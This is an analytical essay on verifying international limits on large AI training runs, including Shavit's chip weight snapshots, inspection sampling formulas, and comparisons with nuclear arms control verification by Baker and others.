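Shavit's version is harder to achieve because the likely forger is the developer that did the training, not a thief. The developer knows the true transcript and can alter it. It may also be willing to pay for two training runs, one to produce the forbidden model and another to present as evidence of compliance.

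His formal definition has three requirements:

- A true transcript passes the check with high probability.
- The check takes at most a time J.
- Nobody can produce a false transcript that reliably passes the check in less than a time F.

A transcript counts as false only if its data or settings differ substantially from the real ones. A good method would have a small J and a very large F. Shavit offers no method that meets the definition and says there may be a long way to go. The whole design depends on such a method, so in 2023 it still lacked an essential part.

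To make forgery harder, Shavit would require developers to generate their starting weights with a known program from a short number, called a seed, so that the Verifier can generate them again. Otherwise, a developer could claim that a snapshot of trained weights shows only the random numbers training began with, or report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the previous one ended, so that none exceeds the limit.

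The chip could also log a hash of the settings and training data at the start of a run, committing the Prover to them. At that point the Prover doesn't know what the weights will be or when the firmware will save them, so it can't choose a false dataset that leads to the right snapshot. The later tests by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud rely on the same idea.

The Verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Even if each test is imperfect, a Prover that cheats risks being caught, because it has to hand over its transcript without knowing how the Verifier will examine it. This secrecy might deter a company more than a state with spies in the inspectorate.

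The snapshot covers only one shard, so a forger might invent the rest of the model around it. Shavit argues informally that this wouldn't be any easier. The neighbouring parts of the network supply the shard's inputs and corrections at every step, so the forger would need to invent a believable history for them too.

### A cluster that both sides trust

The Verifier has to check the transcript without reading it, because it contains the developer's weights, data and methods. Zero-knowledge proofs were far too slow for large models, so Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a group of chips with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. A third party could run it, or the Prover and Verifier could guard it together. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

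1. The Prover regularly reports the hashes of its snapshots and of the matching transcripts. The hashes reveal nothing about the contents.
2. The Verifier chooses some chips to inspect and some parts of the transcripts to test.
3. The Prover loads the real data, settings and weights into the cluster, which hashes them and confirms that they match the earlier report.
4. The cluster reruns the chosen part of the training and compares the result with the snapshot.
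5. If the transcript passes, the cluster runs programs that check the rules, for example by testing the finished model on agreed benchmarks. The Verifier learns only the results.

The procedure still works when reruns are inexact, because the hash on the chip has to match only the copy that the Prover saved at the same moment. The rerun then has to match that copy within a fixed tolerance.

The neutral cluster needs the same type of chip as the original run, or a similar one, and Shavit expects that keeping several such clusters up to date would be difficult. He suggests that the Verifier could sometimes ask questions that only an honest Prover can answer easily. For instance, it could request extra sets of weights between two saved ones, each with a slightly lower error than the last. The Prover would compute these in its own data centre, which would reduce the neutral cluster's work.

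He describes the cluster as doing "small amounts" of computation, but small is relative. The tests by Choi and colleagues add about 1.3% to the compute of the original run before any reruns. The largest training run with a known total is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. Checking it would therefore take

0.013 × 5 × 10^26 = 6.5 × 10^24 operations,

or more than twice the compute that trained PaLM. About 2,500 H100s running at full speed would need a month for it.

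The Prover also has to keep transcripts of its small runs, because if a snapshot has no matching transcript, the Verifier can't tell whether the shard belonged to a large model or a small one. AI companies run many experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The saved weights of a single large run can take up terabytes, and the Prover would have to store them until the Verifier had finished its inspection.

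Shavit thinks governments could justify trusted clusters for other reasons, such as letting outside auditors test a company's model without being able to steal it. The US Census Bureau already runs secure centres where researchers can work with confidential data.

### The directory of chip owners

Inspectors need a complete list to choose chips at random. Otherwise, a Prover could train any model it liked on a secret stock of chips and present only the rest for inspection.

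Shavit would start the list at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world had the manufacturing processes needed for efficient AI chips, and a new plant would be hard to hide because it needs specialised machines that few companies sell. An international group of governments could watch the production lines and count the chips. The factories send their chips to a larger number of companies for cutting and packaging, so each shipment would need secure transport and a record of who received it. If chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

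When a chip reaches its buyer, the directory would link its permanent identity number to the new owner. Owners would have to report sales and damaged chips, and a large unexplained loss would lead to an investigation. Chip inspections would also test the directory, because an inspector who asks for a particular serial number would find out whether the owner still has that chip. Shavit would exempt individuals who buy a few data-centre chips, as long as they hold only a small share of the total.

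No directory like this is publicly available in 2026. The best substitute may be Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which uses company disclosures, analysts' reports and news stories to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. It puts a significant minority of the chips in an "Other" category and leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for China, though these are the chips an inspector would most want to find.

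Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. The directory would lead an inspector to the cloud company, but its customer would hold the training transcript. The design can handle runs split among several cloud providers, according to Shavit, but the rules would have to bind both the owner of the chips and the customer renting them.

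### How many chips to inspect

Attestation alone won't stop an owner from tampering with a chip in private, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that an inspection would reveal. The Verifier could send an inspector to the data centre, or the owner could remove the sensitive storage and ship the chips to a neutral site. The inspector would check each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

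The Verifier doesn't have to examine every chip, since one incriminating snapshot or one altered chip is enough to expose a large run. Shavit calculates the number of chips it has to examine in each monitoring period as

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm / T

The symbols have the following meanings, with values for a Prover that owns 100,000 H100s and trains a model of Chinchilla's size:

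| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | to be calculated |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Compute above which a run counts as large | 5.76 × 10^23 operations |
| a | Operations that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
| C | Number of chips the Prover owns | 100,000 |
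| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The run needs H / a ≈ 6,670 days of work by one chip, so a developer that wants to finish in 30 days needs at least 222 chips. If the inspector picks one of the 100,000 chips at random, the chance that that chip was used in the run is 222 / 100,000, or about 0.22%.

The chip must also have saved a snapshot. If a chip saves snapshots at random, an average of f times a day, the chance that it saves none in Tm days is e^(−f × Tm). Here that is e^(−3), or about 5%, so about 95% of the chips that took part will have at least one snapshot. Each pick therefore succeeds with probability 0.0022 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0021.

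The chance that all s picks fail is (1 − 0.0021)^s. The Verifier wants this to be at most 10%, which requires examining about 1,090 chips a month. That is about 13,300 a year, or 13% of the Prover's chips. The last factor in the formula, Tm / T, applies to runs that outlast a monitoring period. The Verifier has several chances to catch such a run, so it can examine fewer chips each time.

A Prover with only 1,000 chips would have to use more than a fifth of them for the same run. The formula gives about ten inspections a month, or 118 a year. Shavit's table has 132 because it uses −x in place of log(1 − x). This approximation is almost exact when x is tiny, but here x is 0.21. The error is harmless because it only makes the Verifier inspect a few more chips than necessary.

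With this formula, Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least 2H. A snapshot taken before a run reaches H doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there, but in a run of at least 2H every snapshot from the second half does. He argues that a smaller violation may not matter much, since a model's error falls slowly as compute increases. A Verifier that disagrees can halve H and inspect about twice as many chips.

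Shavit also considers how a Prover might rearrange its run to avoid detection. Using fewer chips for longer would make each inspection less likely to find one of them, but the run would also go through more rounds of inspections, and the two effects nearly cancel out. If a run would use 20% of the chips and face a 90% risk of detection, stretching it out enormously would lower the risk only to about 87%. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time would increase the risk, because more chips would carry evidence.

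Several Provers could each contribute a few chips to a shared run, and a government might order its companies to do so. An international Verifier would then have to treat all the chips in the world as if they had one owner, which would require far more inspections.

### Inspectors in 2023 and 2026

Shavit estimated how many inspectors the system would need worldwide. For a scenario a few years ahead, he assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10^25 operations. The formula gives roughly 232,000 inspections a year, which would require 232 inspectors if each could handle 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

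The result depends on the chips' combined speed, a × C, so one can redo the calculation without knowing exactly how many chips exist. Ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100 count the same as 30 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. At that pace, the total would have passed 30 million around May 2026, about three years after Shavit's paper.

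Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report a projection of about 200 million chips by the end of 2028. They use the word "chips", but their current figure of 20 million matches Epoch AI's count in H100 equivalents. The table below again uses 30-day runs, a snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection.

| Run to catch | World's chips, in H100 equivalents | Inspections a year | Inspectors |
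|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations, as in Shavit's estimate | 30 million | 232,000 | 232 |
| 10^25 operations, end of 2025 | 20 million | 153,000 | 153 |
| 10^25 operations, end of 2028 | 200 million | 1.5 million | 1,530 |
| 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4), end of 2025 | 20 million | 3,000 | 3 |
| 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4), end of 2028 | 200 million | 31,000 | 31 |

The figures are rough. Epoch AI converts chips into H100 equivalents by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while Shavit counts 16-bit operations. He also guesses that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day, including a search of each chip for signs of tampering. If inspectors managed only 100 a year, every number in the last column would be ten times as large.

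Even so, the largest runs look easier to catch than Shavit expected, because they occupy a large share of the world's chips. If GPT-6 Astra trained for at least a month on 100,000 chips, and each counted as one H100, about 480 inspections a month across 20 million chips would have had a 90% chance of catching the run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that they were Grace Blackwell systems, which are faster than H100s, so fewer inspections would have been enough.

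Training runs of a given size become harder to catch as the number of chips grows. Finding every run in the world above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 would take more than five times as many inspectors as the IAEA had. Catching a training run of Chinchilla's size would have taken about 2,650 inspectors at the end of 2025.

A government would have less to do if it audited only one company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. To catch a training run of 10^25 operations there, inspectors would have needed to examine about 770 chips a year at the 2023 level and about 13,000 at the 2025 level. Thirteen inspectors could examine the larger number, but they would also need the company's transcripts for every snapshot they found.

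### Who would agree to this

Shavit stresses that the system works only with the Prover's continuing consent. He thinks governments might give it because they want the same assurance about their rivals, as when Russia let Americans inspect its missiles under the START treaties. Chipmakers might support the system if it let them resume sales to countries closed off by export controls. Cautious AI companies could show that they were being careful, and would worry less that competitors were cutting corners.

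Damin Curtis and Alexander Wyckoff, who presented the design favourably on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggest that the United States might not have needed its 2022 restrictions on chip sales to China if China could have credibly promised to train only agreed kinds of model. They also think the system would help even if only a few important countries joined, because outsiders would worry less about what those countries were doing.

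This seems too hopeful about the export controls. The United States also feared that China would use the chips for weapons and surveillance, and it would have had to trust the inspections completely before selling chips it couldn't take back. The argument about a small group of countries is stronger, since the members gain some confidence in each other from the start. But a country that leaves the group keeps its chips, and the inspections can only reveal that it has stopped cooperating.

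Shavit lists steps that don't need a treaty. Companies could publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs and help others check them. They could also let non-profit organisations or government bodies practise inspecting chips in their data centres, which would show what an inspection costs. The hardware measures are the most urgent, because the system may not cover chips sold without them.

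### The gaps in 2026

The problem of chips already sold has grown most clearly. Shavit estimated that the world had fewer than 2 million chips in 2022. Four years later, at least 20 million H100 equivalents exist, and nobody has announced a directory that covers them or snapshot firmware that runs on them. A hidden 1% of these, about 200,000 H100 equivalents, could train a model of Grok 4's size in about a month. If logging became compulsory on new chips and the total kept tripling each year, the old chips would be a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two, but they could still train very large models.

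Shavit concluded that some chips would have to run without snapshots, because scientists use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, which the firmware can't reliably distinguish from training. He also wanted to spare universities and small research projects the cost. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor, and the Verifier has to press for a larger share over time. Exempting 1% of the world's chips would have left out a modest amount of computing power in 2023, but it would now leave out enough to train a frontier model. Curtis and Wyckoff add that other equipment, such as medical devices, may come to use chips that somebody could repurpose for training.

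Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI relied more on later training than on the long first phase. GPT-5 could therefore have fallen under a compute limit set just below GPT-4.5's total, even though it was newer and more capable. But OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, as Epoch AI had predicted for the company's next flagship, so that model would have exceeded the same limit.

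Training runs that were once at the frontier have become routine. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that a single site could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size a month, and expects another site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A regulator concerned about models of that size would have to look for them among dozens of others at the same site.

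Copied weights are as much of a problem now as they were in 2023. Shavit's example timetable makes this worse, because inspectors catch a run up to 30 days after it ends, when its owner may already have copied the model. He suggests that a Verifier could find the run before it finishes by setting the limit at a fraction of the forbidden size and inspecting chips continuously. Setting the limit at a tenth of the forbidden size would take about ten times as many inspections.

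Online reinforcement learning has become the most serious gap in the design, because developers rely on it much more than they did in 2023. The model generates its training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to that data in advance, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his method to this case.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate training a model from running it. Shavit regarded chips that run finished models as an easy case, because the firmware could save the models' weights and the Verifier could check where those weights came from. In reinforcement learning, some chips run the model to produce answers while others update the weights, so a Verifier confirming the training data would need records from both groups. Capacity for this kind of work has also grown. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for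 running AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its total computing power.

As a partial remedy, the chip could log a hash of each batch of answers just before the model trains on it. The Prover then couldn't rewrite the data after seeing the snapshots. But the hash wouldn't show that the model had produced the answers, so the Prover could still slip in forbidden text written by a person or another model.

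## Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms control verification

Shavit's system depends on governments letting inspectors examine chips in their data centres. In April 2023, a month after Shavit's paper, Mauricio Baker of Stanford University published a study of how states came to accept comparable intrusions for nuclear arms control. He did most of the research as an independent contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, but notes that his views aren't necessarily the company's.

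### Three ways of checking nuclear promises

Baker divides nuclear agreements into three groups. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. They may still run nuclear power stations, but the centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore monitors their nuclear material through a system called safeguards.

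Each state declares the amount and location of its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare these accounts with what they find. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched material in storage.

Inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether a few have been emptied, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect whether a little has been taken from each. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of noticing the loss of enough for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics think a bomb could need between an eighth and half that amount. Inspectors typically come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's verification budget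 for 2022 was about $150 million.

The agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited missiles and bombers. The two sides relied on satellites to verify the first, in 1972, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. Inspections began with the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, and continued under START I and New START, which limited long-range weapons. Each side told the other where its missiles were, and the other visited a limited number of sites a year to check. Inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles.

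The INF Treaty also allowed permanent monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and neither group could enter the factory it was watching.

Verifying a ban on nuclear tests requires few site visits, because a nuclear explosion can be detected from far away. A network of about 300 stations detects sound waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. The network operates even though the 1996 treaty banning all tests has never entered into force. Several of the states that must ratify the treaty haven't done so.

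### What inspectors caught and what they missed

Baker reports that the strongest version of each system has had no known major failure. No state is known to have taken a bomb's worth of material from a site under full IAEA safeguards, and the test-ban stations detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. The three missile treaties with inspections led to only one accusation of serious secret cheating. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, about five years after Russia had started work on it. Baker tentatively considers the monitoring adequate, since Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. The United States then withdrew from the treaty, so detecting the violation did not preserve it.

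Weaker verification systems failed, most importantly in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted IAEA inspections, but it ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those that inspectors visited. Outsiders learned how close it had come to a bomb only in 1991, after it lost the Gulf War. The IAEA's agreement with Iraq dealt with declared sites, so in Dahlman's terms, inspectors could check that Iraq's declaration was correct but could do little to check that it was complete. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under agreements of this kind.

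The negotiators who drafted these agreements around 1970 left the gap partly on purpose. According to experts Baker cites, they expected intelligence agencies to report any secret plant, doubted that most states could produce bomb material without outside help, and thought no government would let inspectors look wherever they liked. After Iraq, the IAEA drew up an extra agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that sign it must declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors request access to nearly any location, where they can wipe surfaces and test the cloths for traces of nuclear material.

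Baker acknowledges that the Additional Protocol is nearly untested. Only one state, Iran, is known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying it, and inspectors did find traces of undeclared activity there. The absence of known major failures is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, because few states have tried to beat the strongest systems and a successful cheat might remain unknown. The IAEA also had outside help when it investigated secret facilities in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it investigated mainly because intelligence agencies had tipped it off, and in Iraq it had special powers after the war.

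### Baker's case for qualified optimism

Baker studied states' objections in nuclear negotiations to learn what might stop an AI treaty. He concluded that three concerns would matter most for a treaty verified through AI chips: secrecy and security, direct costs, and the lack of legal and cultural precedents. He calls a difficulty "manageable" if states adopted a nuclear verification system despite a difficulty at least as great, and made it work.

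Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases, which were surely as sensitive as the address of a data centre. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile but not see their design, so the host country put a soft cover over them. The hashes and the neutral cluster in Shavit's design would serve a similar purpose.

States accepted intrusive checks gradually, and early on they would have regarded surprise inspections as an intolerable breach of sovereignty. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and similar small facilities. They later expanded to all of a state's declared nuclear sites, and in the 1990s to the search for secret ones. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to the long-range missiles that mattered more.

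Baker therefore recommends that researchers develop a private, secure and affordable way for an inspector with access to a chip to check that its owner has complied. He also recommends that governments set up an initial, incomplete system with flexible powers, so that they can strengthen it quickly when the political will appears. The IAEA's experience shows why flexibility matters. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the agency could introduce some new techniques by majority vote, but wider inspections needed ratification by each state. Those inspections took years longer to introduce, and many states still haven't accepted them.

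Baker's conclusion depends on two preparations that he calls "tall orders", and most of the difficulty lies in the first. He refers readers to Shavit for the technical problems, but in 2023 Shavit had no proven method for telling a true training transcript from a false one. Baker's history is good evidence that states will sometimes accept inspectors near their secrets, but it can't show that an inspector would know what to look for on an AI chip.

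The plan to start small also carries a risk. The IAEA's system improved because a state nearly built a bomb and was discovered before it succeeded. If an incomplete system for verifying AI training missed a forbidden run, the model's owner could copy the model before anyone fixed the gap.

### Keeping accounts of AI chips

In an appendix, Baker works out how to adapt nuclear verification methods to chips. He imagines a treaty requiring states to report every advanced AI chip and every machine that makes them. Data-centre-grade chips would have to stay in approved locations, and all reported chips would need certain features, including a unique identification number. He stresses that this is not a policy recommendation. He wants to show that inspectors could verify these reports mainly with methods that states have already accepted.

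He then goes through the ways a state might cheat and matches each with possible checks:

| How a state might cheat | How inspectors might notice |
|---|---|
| Make more chips than it reports | Instruments on the chipmaking machines, records of materials bought, permanent monitoring of the factory's exits |
| Build a secret chip factory | Satellites, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites |
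| Remove chips from a data centre | Requests to see chips with randomly chosen identity numbers, cameras |
| Pretend to destroy old chips | Inspectors present at the destruction, or compulsory storage until the chips are obsolete |
| Hide extra chips in a declared data centre | Counting chips, checking the building against its floor plan, watching the exits during a visit |
| Run a secret data centre | Satellites, purchases of data-centre equipment, inspections of suspicious sites |
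| Tamper with chips at a declared site | Examination of a random sample, cameras |

Baker counts at least five layers of defence against secret stocks of chips. Inspectors have at least two ways to detect chips on their way to a secret location and at least two more once the chips are there, and someone involved may also reveal the secret. He counts three layers against tampering: inspections, cameras and human sources. He thinks some of these layers would catch a violation at least 90% of the time, but this is his judgement, since nobody has tried them on chips.

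Accounts of chips would work best if they began at the factory, which is no longer possible for chips already sold. Nuclear inspectors who arrive late can still learn something about the past, as in North Korea, where the IAEA's first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. But an inspector who examines a chip learns nothing about how many others the factory made.

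To estimate the cost, Baker uses a simplified version of Shavit's formula. The number of chips to examine each year is

n = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M / N)

where F is the number of inspection rounds a year, p the desired chance of detection, M the number of chips needed for a serious violation, and N the total number of chips. He takes one round a year, a 90% chance of detection, a violation that uses 10,000 chips for a year, and a world with 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed. This gives

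log(0.1) / log(1 − 10,000 / 2,500,000,000) ≈ 576,000 chips a year.

Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in their inventories and check another 25,000 seals. The chip inspections would involve about three and a half times as many items. He treats anything less than ten times larger as roughly similar, which is a generous standard.

If the same formula uses the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 instead of 2.5 billion chips, it gives only about 4,600 inspections a year. But 10,000 H100s running at full speed for a year perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, so this many inspections would catch only runs nearly as large as Grok 4's or larger. Catching smaller runs would take far more inspections.

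Baker also estimates the cost of interrupting work. To have a 90% chance of finding one of 10,000 guilty chips, inspectors need to examine about 2.3 / 10,000 = 0.023% of all chips, however many there are. He assumes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day, so the share of computing time lost is

0.023% × 100 / 365 ≈ 0.006%.

Even if AI chips produced all of the world's economic output, the loss would be 0.006% of it. Nuclear power sales make up about 0.4% of world output, so if plants lose two days a year to inspections, the loss is about 0.002% of world output. Baker says these figures are very rough. They leave out the cost of building the required features into chips and any slowdown those features cause. He hopes research can keep these costs acceptable but doesn't estimate them.

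### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

Baker lists the differences that weaken his analogy and one that strengthens it. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can find later, but training a model leaves nothing comparable. This matters because testing for particles was a central part of the reforms that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend on intelligence agencies to find secret sites at least as much as the IAEA does.

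Nuclear inspectors also mostly deal with objects they can count, weigh or measure. An AI inspector may have to assess software, hardware and trained models, and Baker finds no obvious precedent for this in nuclear arms control. Shavit's weight snapshots are an attempt to make such inspection possible.

The politics also differed. States negotiated nuclear checks after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, whereas some of the AI risks that worried Baker were still speculative in 2023. He expected states to accept only less costly verification for AI until the risks seemed more pressing.

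The supply chain makes AI easier to monitor than nuclear weapons in one respect. Inspectors could count most new chips at a few factories, whereas uranium mines and nuclear facilities are spread across many countries.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also raise two practical problems. Inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. Verification methods would also need constant revision, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work.

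They also consider AI harder to inspect because a cluster that trains medical models can also train cyberweapons, while the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. Baker counts dual use as a similarity between AI and nuclear technology, since uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Uranium is the closer comparison, but inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched it and have no similar measurement for a chip.

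### Why reassurance can expose a state

An inspector who confirms that a state is keeping its promise usually learns other things as well. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the national security website War on the Rocks, begins with a 1963 dispute. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Earthquake sensors couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have reassured each side, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

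Daley draws on the work of Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this conflict to explain why arms control is rare. A state with too little access can't tell whether its rival is cheating, but one with too much may learn where the rival is vulnerable and use this in a war. Sometimes no level of access is acceptable to both. The United States and the Soviet Union took the danger of too much access seriously enough that START I let each side suspend nearly all the treaty's checks while dispersing its nuclear forces in a crisis. A force is harder to destroy if the enemy doesn't know where it is.

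Some weapons are easier than others to inspect without learning unrelated secrets. Missile silos are visible from space and separate from civilian industry. Biological weapons are harder to inspect because a fermenter can also make beer or vaccines, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets. A large AI data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but like a fermenter it has many uses, and the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

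To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data they exchange. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state could mobilise its computing power in a crisis and which sites do secret work. Daley wants monitoring to have what he calls "filterability", meaning that it separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the monitor collected and kept. The soft cover on New START warheads achieved this for a simple count. Daley considers it still conjecture that anyone can do the same for AI training against a determined state.

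### Six layers of verification

Two years after his nuclear study, Baker published a much more detailed plan, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). His four co-authors included Miles Brundage, the first author of the 2020 report on verifiable claims. The plan draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and RAND released it as a working paper without formal peer review. It covers both training and running models, as long as the activity uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

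Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the IAEA and concluded that a Verifier has to establish four things:

- The Prover produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
- The declared models, data and code satisfy the rules, for example by passing a required safety test.
- The Prover hasn't used its known data centres for anything undeclared.
- The Prover has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

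A Prover that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these four points is easiest to get around. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which would cover all four if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs traces of its work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
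| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Readings show roughly how much computing took place, and trusted chips rerun samples of the declared work | Nobody has solved the estimation problem, and the reruns need a trusted cluster |
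| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states find the evidence hard to check |

The plan's main advance over the 2023 proposals is that it no longer depends on features inside the chip. Some versions of the network taps and sensors could be fitted to chips already sold, which would narrow the largest gap in both Shavit's design and Baker's chip accounts. The sensors would also help an auditor make the comparison the 2020 report suggested, between a lab's capacity and its reported compute. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need a way to estimate how efficiently the chips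 were working.

Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence need no new technology and could start soonest. Large training runs involve many people, any of whom might talk. The IAEA's reliance on tips suggests that these methods would be valuable, but a government could weaken all three by choosing loyal staff and punishing informers.

This matters for how much protection six layers provide. Suppose each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a figure invented for illustration. If they were completely independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

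1 − 0.5^6 ≈ 98%.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but the three technical ones all require recognising a forbidden workload disguised as a permitted one. A good disguise could therefore defeat several of them together, and the true figure would then be lower. According to the working paper, a cheat will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

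Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation or concentrate power. They would limit it to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve the use of any device that can also shut chips down.

### Which nuclear model fits AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used Uppsala University's database of treaties to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties carried out 95% of the inspections themselves, as the Americans and Russians did. In treaties among many states, an international organisation supplied the inspectors about 47% of the time. Organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other.

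For a treaty among many states, the three writers therefore recommend a new international inspectorate. It would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked unusual. Some inspections would start automatically, because states have tended not to demand them when a great power protects the suspected violator. This would reduce the kind of dependence on intelligence tips that Baker found at the IAEA. But electricity data can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one, so automatic triggers could cause many false alarms.

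*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, also came out of the Uppsala event and cast more doubt on Baker's optimism. It scored the intensity of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as the number of checks, how much inspectors could see and whether inspections were automatic. START I scored highest, at about 59, while New START scored 57 and the INF Treaty 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, even though the weapons it covers could kill huge numbers of people.

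Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues think that political conditions better explain the exceptions to this pattern. The strongest verification systems arose mostly between two rivals with equal power to demand inspections. Agreements among many states had weaker checks even when the weapons were equally dangerous. Baker's best examples may therefore be a poor guide to an AI treaty among many countries, most of which have few advanced chips. Wan and colleagues expect AI rules to rely on reporting and on inspections after specified events, with little access to training data or models.

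The scores call for some caution because Wan and colleagues chose the weights, and because a high score means that a treaty provides for intrusive checks but doesn't measure whether those checks catch cheating.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. She takes no side on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", an idea that politicians and AI companies took up in 2023. Of the three tools she discusses in detail, she rates the nuclear inventory list, on which Baker's chip accounts are based, as the least feasible for AI, because only a central authority could oblige companies to list their hardware.

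She considers a public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments much more feasible, since independent researchers could build one without permission. It could serve as a modest version of the incomplete first system that Baker recommended. But the database would miss the most important cases, because a state that hides a data centre won't announce it.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

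Baker hoped that privacy-preserving technology would largely settle the argument over secrecy. Daley, who doesn't discuss Baker's study, thinks that improving one part of a verification system can make another part worse. Even harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity data. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A cautious state would therefore share less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side would then demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

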